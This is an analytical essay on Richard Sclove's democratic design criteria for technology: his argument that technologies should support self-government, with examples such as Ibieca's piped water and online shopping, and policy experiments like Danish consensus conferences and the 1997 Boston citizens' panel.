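# Richard Sclove's Democratic Design Criteria for Technology

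## Why Sclove wanted to judge technologies by their effect on democracy

Richard Sclove is an American political theorist and campaigner who believes a society should judge its technologies first by whether they support or weaken democracy. His democratic design criteria are a provisional list of standards for making that judgement, covering matters such as community life, work and local self-government. He expects other people to dispute and amend them.

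Sclove came to the subject through nuclear power. In *Living Democracy*, a 1996 Democracy Now! interview, he recalled that wherever he tried to go to college, someone was trying to build a nuclear plant next door, and he began to wonder why the neighbours had no say. He took a bachelor's degree in environmental studies at Hampshire College, then a master's in nuclear engineering at MIT, which he joked was in effect a degree in "anti-nuclear engineering", and a doctorate in political science. He also held a postdoctoral fellowship in economics at Berkeley, according to his biography at CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, and much of his quarrel is with economic reasoning. He founded the Loka Institute, a small non-profit in Amherst, Massachusetts, that campaigns for public influence over research and technology.

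Sclove published an early version of the argument in 1992 as "The Nuts and Bolts of Democracy", a chapter in a volume edited by the political theorist Langdon Winner. In 1994 he published *Democratizing Technology*, a short article for university readers. A note with the article announced a forthcoming book called *Technology and Freedom*, which appeared in 1995 as *Democracy and Technology*. In 1996 the American Political Science Association gave it the Don K. Price Award for the year's best book on science, technology and politics.

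### From self-rule to the control of technology

The core of the book is an argument in three steps:

1. Citizens ought to be able to take part in shaping the basic conditions of their society.
2. Technologies are among those conditions. They affect who meets whom, who depends on whom and who gives the orders, much as laws and institutions do.
3. So citizens ought to be able to take part in shaping technologies, and the technologies they end up with ought to leave them able to go on governing themselves.

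Step 1 rests on a view of freedom that Sclove takes largely from Kant. A free person acts on self-chosen principles and respects the same freedom in everyone else. Members of a society can all be free in this sense only if each has an equal part in making the arrangements that bind them. In the review essay *Increasing Public Participation in Science and Technology Policy*, Foltz notes that the book also uses Kant to argue that technology is only a means to human ends, so nobody should pursue it for its own sake.

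Sclove believes self-rule requires more than voting every few years. He borrows the term strong democracy from the political theorist Benjamin Barber for a form of democracy in which citizens regularly and directly help shape their society's basic conditions. Westhues (1996), in a *Review of Richard E. Sclove, Democracy and Technology*, contrasts this with what Barber calls thin democracy, which consists of little more than competitive elections. In a strong democracy, citizens also help define the options from which they later choose. This matters for technology because most people first meet a new system after its designers have settled what it will do. Asked in 1996 about unequal access to the internet, Sclove told Democracy Now! that a more urgent problem was that companies were inventing the system for profit and the public had no voice in what it would get access to.

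Someone content with thin democracy can reject step 1, arguing that voters elect legislators, legislators regulate technology, and perhaps no one is entitled to more control than that. Sclove's answer is partly factual. His 1994 article cited government officials who said that three groups dominated American technology policy: the Pentagon with the national weapons laboratories, elite academic scientists, and business. His book calls the result a "covert politics" inside corporate headquarters and government bureaucracies, in a line quoted in a review by Scott London and reproduced in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of 1990s forecasts about the internet. If he is right, technology policy is already political, but very few people take part. These facts alone don't show that direct participation is the remedy, though. Better legislatures might be enough, and ruling them out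 requires the Kantian premise.

Doughty (1998), reviewing Sclove's book, describes its position as that technology is an influential social structure but does not wholly determine how people live. Sclove rejects two common views, that technology is neutral and that it drives history by itself. He argues that both make technologies more powerful in practice, because people who believe either one stop looking at what their technologies are doing. In a 1996 interview, he attributed the second view to both Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House and an enthusiast for new technology, and the Unabomber, who had mailed bombs in protest against it. Both treated technology as a "seamless juggernaut" that one must either embrace whole or blow apart, and overlooked the institutions that decide which technologies to develop.

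Technologies differ from laws in that a law binds everyone in its territory, while anyone who dislikes television can choose not to buy one. To defend the comparison, Sclove has to argue that other people's purchases change life for those who didn't buy, and most of his examples try to show this.

Sclove put democracy ahead of health, prosperity and convenience because, as he told Democracy Now!, it is "the background condition we need" for deciding what else matters. People disagree about how much weight each good deserves, and they need a fair way to settle the disagreement. A technology that damages democracy therefore damages the means of correcting every other mistake. He has stated this priority with varying strength. In 1996 he called democracy "a first-order consideration". In "Reinventing Technology Assessment", a 2010 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that anyone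 assessing a technology should always consider society's basic democratic structure and should "arguably" give it priority.

### Effects that nobody bought the technology for

Sclove distinguishes a technology's focal effects, which are the ones people build or buy it for, from its nonfocal effects, which are all the others, including those on social and political life.

Sclove's standard example is Ibieca, a small village in north-eastern Spain that piped water into its houses in the early 1970s. Until then, villagers had fetched water from a public fountain, using donkeys to help carry it, and women had washed laundry together at a shared basin. Afterwards, families gradually bought washing machines, and people stopped gathering at the fountain and basin. The piped water had its intended, or focal, effect of supplying homes and sparing people much heavy work. It also had nonfocal effects.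 Women lost the place where they had talked about the men and village affairs, and donkeys lost one of their uses, which made it easier to replace them with tractors.

The observations come from the anthropologist Susan Harding, who lived in the village for her fieldwork and published *Remaking Ibieca* in 1984. The book describes how a farming community changed under Franco as family agriculture gave way to machines and markets, and the deserted fountain is only one of the many changes she recorded. Sclove adds the inference that the water system helped to loosen the bonds between villagers, and that looser bonds are a loss to democracy.

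One village cannot establish either half of that claim. Tractors and commercial farming reached Ibieca in the same period as the pipes, and they could also have drawn people away from the fountain. Without a similar village that kept its old water supply, it is hard to say how much the plumbing contributed. The political half is odd because Spain was a dictatorship until Franco's death in 1975 and held no free municipal elections until 1979. The women at the washbasin had informal influence, and Sclove treats their talk as something self-government could grow from. He gives the general reason in a passage of the 1995 book, also held in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, which describes community as a "social foundation for self-governance". Neighbours who talk regularly find out which grievances they share and whom they can rely on, so they can act together. Ibieca makes it plausible that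 a water pipe could affect politics in this way. It also shows why nobody would have checked for the effect, since water engineers have no reason to measure how much neighbours talk.

Other nonfocal effects come from several technologies acting together. Cars made American streets noisy and dangerous to linger in. Air conditioning and television, to which the 1994 article adds central heating, made it more pleasant to stay indoors. Sclove argues that together they have ended much of the outdoor socializing through which neighbours used to know one another. The combination matters because each device removes an alternative that the others leave open. A family with a television but no air conditioning may still sit on the porch on a hot evening, if the street is quiet enough to talk in. An analyst who studied only the air conditioner would notice the cooler rooms and larger electricity bill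 but overlook the empty street. Sclove therefore wants people to look at the whole technological order, meaning all of a society's technologies taken together. His later report *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), the longer companion to the magazine essay, keeps this point and has separate boxes on indirect political effects and on "synergisms".

Sclove expects his audience to recognise the example and does not measure it. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam later guessed that electronic entertainment, above all television, explained about a quarter of the decline in American civic life, and suburban sprawl and commuting about a tenth. He thought the passing of an unusually civic generation explained more than either. These estimates fit the direction of Sclove's claim but suggest he may have overstated the size of the effect.

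Nonfocal effects can affect some people more than others. Sclove noted in 1994 that secretaries and key-punch operators, most of them women, were among the workers most likely to have computers monitoring their pace. Such effects are not always permanent. In the same article, he describes how people with disabilities lobbied for public transport vehicles that could take wheelchairs, after being told that no one could design them. The change also helped people with prams and shopping carts. The Old Order Amish are his example of a whole community that considers nonfocal effects when choosing technologies. Foltz observes that they have adopted some modern technologies that strengthen their common life and refused others that would have hurt it, a more selective policy than outsiders usually credit them with.

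### A democratic process and a democratic result

Step 3 sets two standards. The procedural standard tests how people made a decision about technology, for example whether those affected had a say. The substantive standard tests the resulting technology itself, for example whether it leaves a town able to govern itself. Sclove drew the same distinction in a Democracy Now! discussion of the 1996 election. He gave both American parties an F "procedurally" because neither proposed to involve more people in decisions about science and technology, and then judged the Republicans worse "substantively" for cutting research on energy efficiency and the environment.

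"No innovation without participation", the slogan most closely attached to Sclove, covers only his first demand, that people participate in decisions about technology. The line comes from the *Washington Post* and introduces *Democracy and Technology*, his interview with Beth Simone Noveck twenty-five years after the book. The design criteria come from his second demand, that the technologies themselves support democracy. According to the abstract of a National Science Foundation grant for developing the criteria, listed in the database Grantome, scholars had studied the role of experts and ways to broaden participation but had made little effort to ensure that democratic processes produce "substantively democratic" technologies, meaning ones that help, directly or indirectly, to perpetuate democratic values, procedures and institutions.

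A fair process for choosing technologies is not enough to protect democracy. If Ibieca had held a referendum on piped water in 1970, with every adult voting, the proposal would almost certainly have passed, and voters could have approved it without considering what would happen to the washbasin. Voters, like buyers, attend to focal effects. They also tend to consider technologies one at a time, so they can approve cars, then air conditioning, then television, without ever voting on the combined effect on their street. Even a fully informed majority might knowingly give up some of its power to govern itself, as an electorate can vote fairly for a ruler who then abolishes elections. Conversely, a benevolent ministry could impose a technology that suits local self-government very well, but the people living with it would have had no part in the choice.

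Foltz thinks the second demand is hard to reconcile with the first. He argues that if participation is key, no theorist can set the structure of a participatory society in advance, because that structure has to come from participation itself. The grant abstract describes the criteria as "contestable", which partly answers him. Citizens may revise or reject the criteria, but until they do, the criteria ensure that someone raises the question the Ibieca referendum would have missed. Because a majority can overrule them, however, the criteria cannot guarantee a democratic result either, only make one more likely.

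### The dispute with cost-benefit analysis

Governments and companies usually begin decisions about technology by asking whether the benefits exceed the costs. A cost-benefit analyst estimates how much money each affected person would pay for a gain or accept for a loss, adds up the figures, and recommends the option with the largest surplus. Sclove objected that analysts define costs and benefits too narrowly. A technology can be cheap and convenient, he told Democracy Now!, and "at the same time be subverting democracy", which a cost-benefit analysis would not record. Parsons's *Review of “Making Technology Democratic”* quotes a passage from the mid-1990s in which Sclove warned that a society that ignored such effects could expect rising productivity along with falling political engagement, weaker communities and wider disparities of wealth.

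Sclove also doesn't think that consumers' choices reveal what people want overall. He predicted in 1996 that online commerce would have a "cybernetic Walmart effect", drawing revenue away from local shops as out-of-town superstores had done. If half the residents of a town move a third of their shopping online, local shops lose a sixth of their sales, which is enough to close some of them. The town then loses some of its street life and some of the local business community that its government can deal with. Every resident may have wanted the shops to survive, but none of them could choose to buy one item online and keep the high street.

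Economists have a good answer to much of this. They call side effects on people outside a transaction externalities, and have worried about them for a century. If street life is valuable, the analyst should estimate its value from surveys or house prices and include it; leaving it out is a flaw in the particular study, not in the method. The analysis also doesn't have to decide everything. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 1996, recommended cost-benefit analysis as an aid to regulators but insisted that they also weigh important factors that resist quantification. The economists' point about trade-offs is harder to answer. Piped water saved the people of Ibieca, especially the women, hours of hauling and scrubbing. Someone who puts democracy first has to say how much of that labour a livelier washbasin was worth, and calling democracy a "first-order consideration" doesn't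 settle that. The villagers bought washing machines, which is some evidence of their own view.

Sclove can accept better accounting and still object to letting it settle the matter. What people would pay depends on what they have, so a rich household weighs more in the sum than a poor one, though citizens are supposed to count equally. A survey taken before the pipes went in would have missed the loss of the fountain as a meeting place, because the villagers did not expect it. Somebody must also make the political choice of which effects to include and how to price them. The claim that democracy is a background condition is strongest here, because people need a fair way to decide which effects matter before anyone can add them up.

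The claim is weaker as a reason for preferring more democracy to more of anything else. A society needs enough democracy to correct its mistakes, but a small loss from a healthy level may do little harm. Health, literacy and free time are background conditions too, since a woman who spends her mornings carrying water has less time for politics. If what matters is staying above some threshold, the economist and Sclove disagree less than they seem to, and they can argue case by case about whether a technology threatens it. Sclove's best reply is that a society can fall below the threshold through a series of purchases, such as cars, air conditioners and televisions, each too small to look like a threat when assessed alone.

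## What the criteria say and how to apply them

Telling a town council to choose technologies that support democracy gives it very little to work with. Sclove's criteria break the idea into things a council could look for in a bus system or a telephone network. He set them out in *Democracy and Technology*, often pairing something to seek with something to avoid. In paraphrase, they are:

| Area | Criterion | Democratic purpose |
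|---|---|---|
| Community | Seek a balance of technologies that people use cooperatively, use alone, and use to reach beyond their own community. Avoid any that set up authoritarian relations. | Citizens who know one another can act together, and privacy and outside ties protect them from local pressure. |
| Work | Seek varied work that people can direct and schedule themselves. Avoid work that is meaningless or damages their capacity for independent judgement. | People practise making decisions, or get out of practice, during the working day. |
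| Political equality | Avoid technologies that distort or impoverish people's beliefs. | Citizens need to see their situation clearly to judge what to do about it. |
| Political equality | Help disadvantaged people take a full part in public life. Avoid propping up illegitimate hierarchies. | Each citizen should have an equal say. |
| Local self-government | Keep a technology's harms within the jurisdiction that chose it. | The people who suffer the harm can then vote on it. |
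| Local self-government | Seek relative local economic self-reliance. | A town that depends on distant firms has fewer real choices. |
| Local self-government | Seek technologies and public spaces that suit a decentralized, federated politics. | People have more influence in small units, which still need to cooperate. |
| Lasting democracy | Seek ecological sustainability. | Later citizens need the means to govern themselves too. |
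| Lasting democracy | Seek flexibility locally and variety globally. | People can change their minds and learn from places that chose differently. |

Sclove's 2010 report *Reinventing Technology Assessment* uses a table of questions instead of criteria to examine how technologies affect a community's democratic structure. Questions suit a provisional list better because people can use them to look at a technology's effects without the pass-or-fail judgment that criteria seem to call for.

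### The reasons for each criterion

Roads illustrate most of the criteria. *The Ghost in the Modem* (Sclove and Scheuer, 1994), a *Washington Post* essay, describes what interstate highways did to America as a warning to anyone planning a national computer network. The essay is not organized around the criteria, but most of its complaints correspond to one.

The community criterion is to balance different sorts of technology, because each sort has its own danger. A village where everyone must use the same washbasin may be sociable, but it may also be a hard place to dissent. In a suburb of private houses and cars, people have privacy but few reasons to meet. Sclove and Scheuer blamed the highways for pushing America towards this kind of isolation, in suburbs that had no sidewalks and where housewives spent their days increasingly alone.

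In a strong democracy, people have to weigh options and argue for them, and Sclove worried that someone who works at a machine's pace all day gets no practice at either. His example of what to avoid was typists whose employers monitored them by computer. As a better model, he pointed to Sweden, Norway and Germany, where workers had helped design new production systems. The political theorist Carole Pateman had already argued in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) that having a say at work prepares people for politics. Attempts to measure this effect have since had mixed results, so the mechanism behind this criterion is plausible but unproven.

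The criterion about beliefs is the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide which beliefs are distorted. One of Sclove's examples that fits it is the electronic town meeting, in which citizens would debate and vote through their screens. According to a review by Scott London, excerpted by Elon University, Sclove warned that such meetings lose the sense of face-to-face confrontation and make it easier for elites to manipulate citizens. Whoever frames the question and picks the speakers can steer an audience whose members cannot ask one another what they think. An assessor can therefore apply the criterion by checking who controls the information, without deciding which opinions are true.

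The ban on hierarchy covers only illegitimate hierarchy, so it allows the authority of air traffic controllers and surgeons. Urban freeways are an example of what it forbids. Their builders demolished many poor and minority neighbourhoods and encircled others with roads that cut them off, harming one group for the benefit of another group's commute.

Highways also fail the criterion that harms should stay local. Sclove and Scheuer listed air pollution and global warming among the consequences of highways, and no town can confine either within its borders. Taken strictly, the criterion would rule out most engines. A more workable reading is that decisions about technologies whose harms spread beyond one locality should be made at a wider level, which is one reason Sclove wants local governments to federate.

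Sclove calls for only "relative" local economic self-reliance, so a town need not produce everything it uses. He is worried about towns that depend on one employer based elsewhere, because they have to give that employer what it wants no matter whom they elect. Public space matters to local politics for a similar reason. Shopping malls replaced the general store, the soda fountain and the town square, but gave teenagers and old people only "a semblance of community space", and a mall's owner can usually turn away someone collecting signatures.

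Westhues compared Sclove's insistence on decentralized power and sustainability with E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful*, a 1973 book in favour of modest, local technology. Sclove includes sustainability among his criteria on democratic grounds. A generation that burns the oil or ruins the soil makes decisions for later generations, who had no vote, and leaves them fewer decisions of their own.

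The highways are an especially good example of inflexibility. When Congress passed the Interstate Highway Act in 1956, only about half of American families owned a car. The act reserved gasoline taxes for road building, public transport declined, and people who had managed without a car found they needed one to shop or hold a job. Global variety is partly a safeguard against this, because if some places keep their trams, others can see how trams work and copy them.

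Sclove's list has no separate criterion for citizens' ability to understand and alter a system, though many people would expect one. The power to alter a system comes mostly under flexibility. Understanding follows less directly, from the criterion on beliefs and from the demand for work that exercises judgement. People can have one ability without the other. A town may be free to replace a sealed electricity meter that nobody there understands, while engineers may fully understand a dam but be unable to move it. Someone applying Sclove's criteria would identify the problem with the dam more easily than the problem with the meter.

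### What sort of list it is

Some of these provisional criteria are more open to dispute than others. The demand for equal influence follows almost directly from Sclove's Kantian premise about equal freedom. The case for local economic self-reliance also depends on several claims about how economies affect politics, any of which evidence could overturn. A reader who accepts the premise could therefore reject self-reliance without contradiction, but would find it hard to reject equal influence.

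The criteria apply to single devices and to the technological order as a whole. According to the abstract in Grantome, democratic technologies support democracy both "individually and collectively". Some criteria only make sense collectively, such as the balance between cooperative, individual and long-distance technologies. A telephone is a long-distance technology that does no harm to this balance in a town with plenty of places to meet, but it might deserve more suspicion in a town that has lost them. Other criteria apply to one device at a time. For example, a machine that lets a supervisor count a typist's keystrokes is authoritarian wherever it is used.

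The list is harder to use than it looks, because an assessor has to know what technologies a community already has before judging whether a new one helps, and the answer may change when the next one arrives. The criteria also set no thresholds for how much of its food or credit a town should supply for itself, or for how many sociable technologies make up for an isolating one.

The criteria also leave out most of what people want from a technology, such as speed, low cost, safety and beauty. A vaccine could score no better than a placebo on nearly every row of the table. Sclove is trying to fill a gap in existing guides to choosing technologies, though this omission would be absurd in a complete guide. In *Counter the Cybernetic Wal-Mart Effect*, Sclove (2000) compared policy analysis that ignores democracy to a restaurant review that covers the menu, prices and service but omits that diners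 have caught fatal diseases there. He wanted effects on democracy to have "a central place" in the analysis, which leaves room for other considerations. But the comparison assumes what he needs to show, since few effects on democracy are as deadly or as easy to trace as food poisoning.

### A worked case: the computer networks of the 1990s

Sclove applied his criteria to computer networks when few households were connected and companies were still deciding what to build. Vice President Al Gore was promoting an "information superhighway", modeled on his father's interstate highways. Its focal effects would be to carry messages, entertainment and shopping into the home. An assessor using the criteria would then ask what other effects it would have.

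The networks do best on links beyond the local community. In his 1995 book, Sclove accepted that they could counter local narrow-mindedness, let people belong to many associations and movements, and give power to isolated or marginalized groups. They could also help people in different societies understand one another and coordinate. These are large democratic gains. A person with a rare disease, or the only gay teenager in a village, may find their first allies online.

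Sclove was more doubtful about what networks would do to relations between neighbours. Georgetown University's *Anti-Utopianism*, a short page on electronic democracy, summarizes five of his objections:

- Electronic contact loses the unspoken context of a meeting in person.
- Screens encourage passivity and withdrawal.
- People can leave an online group at once, so shallow ties may replace lasting ones.
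- People's bodies stay in one place while their attention goes elsewhere, which may make them indifferent to those living nearby.
- Scattered networks can weaken people's ability to govern the places they live in.

Passivity is a fairer criticism of television than of a medium in which people write to one another. The ease of leaving is a more serious problem for democracy. Two neighbours who disagree about a road have some reason to compromise because they will go on living beside it, while a subscriber who dislikes an argument on a mailing list can leave.

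The last objection is that networks breach the criterion of local self-government. In a passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Sclove argued that a community's boundaries should roughly match those of the territory to which its officials are accountable. Elections, schools and drains are all organized by place. If the residents of a town each spend their evenings online with a different scattered group, they may all have rich social lives and still be unable to get a bus route restored, because the people they know can't vote there. But the objection assumes that online ties replace local ones, and time spent online could instead replace time spent watching television.

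Equal influence was also at risk. Sclove imagined "technorich cronies" lobbying senators electronically while their poorer neighbours had no connection. He and Scheuer had some evidence that this would happen. A study released in May 1994 by groups including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People found that low-income and minority communities were underrepresented in telephone companies' first plans for advanced networks. If senators began to hear more from constituents online, a letter from someone offline would count for less than before.

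Sclove's most developed argument concerns local shops. "Cyberspace is going to finish what Wal-Mart started," he told the *New York Times* in 1994. This cybernetic Walmart effect begins when half the residents move a third of their shopping online. In his 2000 essay, Sclove concentrated on what happens next. Some shops close, those that remain offer less choice, and people who preferred to shop in town have to go elsewhere. If the other half of the residents then move a third of their shopping online too, the loss doubles from a sixth of the original sales to a third, and more shops close. Systems theorists call this a positive feedback loop, in which a change causes more of the same change.

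He expected online trade to compete with more kinds of local business than superstores had, including travel agents, lawyers, stockbrokers and accountants. Small firms could also go online, but he thought the cost of attracting customers to a website would favour a few large companies. This would weaken the ties between neighbours and move decisions about the town's economy to distant headquarters, where the town's voters had little influence.

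The forecast was right about the direction of change. The US Census Bureau put online sales at around 1% of American retail in 2000 and about 16% in 2024, and large companies took much of that trade. The figures do not show how much of the trade came from small local shops and how much from malls and superstores, which had already taken many of the small shops' customers. They also cannot show that political life suffered as a result, which is the part of the argument that matters for the criteria.

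By Sclove's criteria, the commercial network of the 1990s does well on outside ties but threatens local self-government, equal influence and economic self-reliance. It may also fail on flexibility, because once enough local businesses have closed, people who would rather stay offline no longer can. Sclove wanted networks that would add to local community instead of replacing it, and thought they were unlikely to appear "without concerted democratic struggle". He did not conclude that anyone should ban the commercial network.

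Elon University's copy of *Time to Exit the Information Superhighway?*, a version of the 1994 essay, proposes that the federal government require trials of alternative electronic services and evaluate their social effects. Lay people would take part in the decisions. A modest tax on electronic shopping would pay for projects to build up local communities. By 2000 Sclove had specified that the tax would cover mail-order catalogues as well as online sales, and that towns could spend their share on benches, playgrounds, theatres and meeting halls.

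With these changes, the same cables and computers fare differently under the criteria. The tax slows the loss of business from local shops and pays for places to meet, and public terminals would help people who could not afford a computer. Two real networks suggest how much design can matter. In 1989 Santa Monica, California, opened a free Public Electronic Network for residents, with terminals in its libraries. Homeless people used it to argue their case with better-off residents, and together they won showers, washing machines and lockers from the city. "Neighboring in Netville" (2003), by Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman, reports that in a newly built Toronto suburb, residents with a high-speed connection and a neighbourhood email list recognized about three times as many neighbours as residents without them. The residents also used the list to organize against the developer, which is close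 to what Sclove meant by a collective capacity to govern a place.

Both networks were designed to be local, so they support his claim that design matters and are evidence against the idea that screens always separate neighbours. Santa Monica also shows the limits of free access. Everyone could log on, but a small number of heavy users came to dominate the discussions, and their abuse drove others away.

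### When two criteria conflict

Outside ties and local self-government compete for people's free time. Sclove advises looking for a balance and preferring designs that add a new kind of contact without removing an old one. This advice works well for the Toronto email list but is less help to the gay teenager, because the local community may be the problem and replacing it with a distant one could increase the teenager's freedom. The community criterion allows for this interest, since it also values individual and long-distance technologies, but it does not specify how much local cohesion a town should give up for someone it treats badly.

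The shopping tax creates a conflict between economic self-reliance and equality. A sales tax takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, so using it to protect the high street could hurt the people whose influence most needs protecting. Sclove noticed this and suggested rebating part of the revenue to people on low incomes. He changes the policy to satisfy both criteria, which is better than ranking them where possible. A rebate based on income would still miss some people. A well-paid wheelchair user who shops online because the local shops have steps would pay the tax and get nothing back, although Sclove also asks for technologies that help disadvantaged people take a full part in life.

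The computer scientist Sara Baase objected in 1997 that such taxes involved "a huge degree of coercion" against businesses and consumers. Sclove replied that a tax makes an activity more expensive without forbidding it, and that untaxed online shopping is also coercive, because it gradually removes the choice of shopping in town. He compared his proposal to green taxes, which charge polluters for harm that market prices leave out. His reply is good if the feedback loop is as strong as he believed, but if most shops would survive anyway, the tax charges people for a harm they are not causing. The United States eventually took a more modest step. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed states to make out-of-state sellers collect ordinary sales tax, which removed an advantage online shops had but did not set aside money for meeting halls.

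Sclove gives one firm rule of priority, that "our citizen-selves ought to be sovereign over our consumer-selves". It ranks the health of democracy above cheap goods. It cannot settle a conflict between two criteria, because a citizen has an interest in both. The list assigns no weights to the criteria, and Sclove leaves the weighing to citizens. Two towns with the same network and the same list could reasonably decide differently. One might tax online shopping to save its high street, while the other leaves it untaxed because many residents can't easily get to a shop.

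## How the criteria were meant to enter design and policy, and what was tried

Sclove left citizens to weigh the criteria against one another, and he had a process in mind for this. Citizens would discuss the provisional list, change what they disagreed with, and use the amended list to compare different designs for the same job. The people who fund research, regulate industries or plan towns would then take the findings into account.

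The criteria might have made a difference in the United States in the late nineteenth century, when sewage in the drinking water gave people in many cities typhoid and state governments began appointing regional authorities to manage water and sewers. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove recounts that public health improved dramatically but towns lost control of these services, as they did of roads, ports, energy and telephones. He believes that towns could have cleaned their water by local means available at the time. If so, someone applying the criteria would have asked about those means before the new authorities took over.

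Sclove wanted people to apply the criteria across the whole technological order. The size of that job makes it difficult, and according to the grant abstract in Grantome, it requires an institution or procedure to make it practicable. He proposed or tried several. But a panel of lay people can deliberate well about a technology without considering local self-government, and its success would then be evidence for participation but not for the criteria.

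### The policy tools of 1994

Sclove published his main policy proposals in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in January 1994. The Clinton administration was promoting robotics, high-speed trains and the information superhighway to help American companies compete, and Sclove complained that it was consulting few of the people whose taxes would help pay. He suggested several remedies:

| Tool | How it would work | Where the criteria could enter |
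|---|---|---|
| Social and political impact statements | Congress requires a study before anyone introduces a significant new technology or builds a major installation, such as a large power plant. | As a checklist of effects to look for |
| Voluntary social trials | Communities try different versions of a system, and scholars compare the social results. | As a guide to what to measure |
| Community research centres | Centres on or near campuses study local concerns, hold public forums and help prepare the impact statements. | Wherever a local group asks about them |
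| Lay seats on advisory panels | Members of the public join scientists on government panels, or advise separately. | Wherever lay members raise them |
| Tax credits tied to social aims | Companies earn larger credits for research or equipment that serves aims such as good jobs or a clean environment. | As conditions for the credit |

Sclove does not mention his design criteria in the article, so the last column shows where they would fit.

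He modelled the impact statements on the environmental ones that federal agencies have had to write since 1970. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the environmental harm its project would do but may then go ahead anyway. Sclove's statements would probably have had the same limit, so officials could have weakened a town's government as long as they first described how. The statements would still have put such effects on record, which is useful when nobody would otherwise have asked about them.

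Telecommunications companies already ran market trials before investing tens of billions of dollars, and Sclove thought that adding a social trial, an independent study of the social effects, would cost little more. But such a trial would miss some of the effects that worried him most. Online shopping closes high-street shops only after much of the town has changed its habits, and a trial in a few hundred homes would end long before that. Asked in 1996 how likely social trials were, he told Democracy Now! that they were feasible technically and economically but "politically, not probable" unless activists could build a popular movement to demand them.

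Sclove wanted foundations to pay for this work at first, and eventually a modest tax on federal research and development. The Human Genome Project already set aside 3% of its budget to study the project's social implications. Federal research and development cost about $72 billion a year by his 1996 figure, so a 3% tax would have raised about $2.2 billion a year.

In much of the article, Sclove argues for participation on its own merits. He pointed out that Monsanto spent $300 million developing a hormone to increase cows' milk production before facing years of opposition from consumers and family farmers, whom it could have consulted at the start. That is a good reason to consult people, but it would appeal equally to a company with no interest in democracy. One proposal comes closer to the criteria. Sclove wanted the research centres to help regions match local production to local demand,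 as faculty at Ball State University were doing for Indiana farmers. This proposal applies the criterion of relative economic self-reliance, though he didn't call it that.

### Danish panels and Dutch science shops

Sclove's favourite precedent was the consensus conference, a method developed by the Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament. The Board advertised for volunteers or wrote to a random sample of about 2,000 people. From the 100 to 200 who replied, it picked around 15 who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the subject. This lay panel spent two weekends reading and preparing questions, then heard from experts at a four-day public forum in the parliament building. On the second day the panel cross-examined the experts, who then left. The panel wrote its own report, in which the experts could correct only factual errors, and presented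 it at a national press conference.

In May 1996 Sclove told Democracy Now! that Denmark had held 12 of these conferences. His 2010 report lists 13 by the end of 1995 and 24 by 2005, when they stopped because the Board could no longer afford them.

In 1996 he also credited the conferences with leading Parliament to limit genetic screening by employers and insurers, go slow on animal biotechnology, and prohibit the irradiation of any food except dry spices. He repeated these claims in 2010, but that isn't independent confirmation. Denmark did restrict employers' use of health information in 1996 and insurers' use of genetic information in 1997. However, the consensus conference on mapping the human genome took place in 1989, and many other things could have influenced Parliament in the seven or eight years between. There is better evidence that legislators valued the reports. Simon Joss, a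 researcher, interviewed Danish members of parliament and, as Sclove reports it, found them generally appreciative of the conferences, with several eagerly pulling the reports down from their office shelves. Legislators evidently valued the reports, but the interviews don't establish that the reports changed any votes.

These conferences did not test Sclove's criteria. The first took place in 1987, before he had published any, and the panels judged by their own standards. The 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals feared that patents would encourage people to see animals purely as objects, and that people might come to see one another the same way. It considered genetically engineered pets "entirely unacceptable" but accepted the use of animals to develop a cancer treatment. So lay people can notice nonfocal effects without a checklist. But these are moral concerns about how to treat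 living things, and a panel could settle them without asking how the technology would affect self-government.

In the Netherlands, Sclove admired the science shops, university centres that do research for community groups, trade unions and local governments. He reported in 1996 that the country's 13 universities had 50 such centres, which carried out about 2,500 studies a year. The United States would have needed 42,000 a year to match that rate per person. The shops had helped workers judge how new production processes would affect their jobs, and had helped environmental groups trace industrial pollution. One study assessed the market for an independent women's radio station. The shops give people without money some of the research capacity that companies and armies already have. But clients choose the questions, and someone worried about leukaemia near a chemical plant may ask about the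 chemicals rather than the plant's effects on democracy.

### Boston, 1997

Sclove expected the Danish model to reach the United States, and in a 1995 article quoted by Elon University he suspected that the only question was "when and where". He was a lead organizer when it was tried at Tufts University, near Boston, in April 1997. Fifteen people from the Boston area studied telecommunications and the future of democracy. According to the Co-Intelligence Institute, they heard ten hours of expert testimony and deliberated late into the night. Sclove (2001), in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, lists three of their demands: protection for privacy on the internet, compulsory community involvement in telecommunications policy, and the return of a percentage of high-tech companies' earnings to communities and non-profit organizations.

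The organizers had no government sponsor and no budget for experts' fees, and most of the experts would not commit to two days. The organizers therefore dropped the session in which the lay panel cross-examines all the experts together and can play them off against one another, which Sclove regretted. Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House telecommunications subcommittee, said he hoped others would repeat the process elsewhere. But no government body had commissioned the report, so none was committed to answering it.

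The Boston panel came closer to Sclove's concerns than the Danish panels had. Returning high-tech earnings to communities has much the same purpose as his tax on online shopping. But the panel's subject already included the future of democracy, so the experiment couldn't show whether lay people would have raised it themselves. The experiment also wasn't designed to test the criteria. The grant abstract in Grantome gives the substantive goal as giving non-experts a chance to develop and publicize informed judgements about telecommunications.

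### Putting the criteria into a workshop

Sclove's most direct attempt to put the criteria to use was a project that the National Science Foundation funded under the number SES-9810037. Earlier research had concentrated on who takes part in decisions and neglected the technologies that result. He proposed to fill that gap by adapting the scenario workshop, another European method. Organizers write several competing stories of daily life in some future community, each with its own mix of technologies. The participants then work through four steps:

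1. They criticize each story constructively.
2. They use the revised stories to develop a vision of the future they would prefer for their own community.
3. They identify what stands in the way, such as laws, costs, technical problems or habits.
4. They draw up plans for overcoming these barriers.

The stories suit Sclove's purpose because they show many technologies at once, so participants can notice combined effects that they would probably miss in a consensus conference on a single device.

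The project would change the method in three ways. Sclove would use the criteria to evaluate stories and discussions from earlier workshops. He would revise the stories so that participants paid more attention to how each choice affected democracy. He would also write new stories and exercises to help participants debate the criteria, refine them and use them in their own assessments. He hoped this would give planners and policymakers a practical alternative to cost-benefit analysis.

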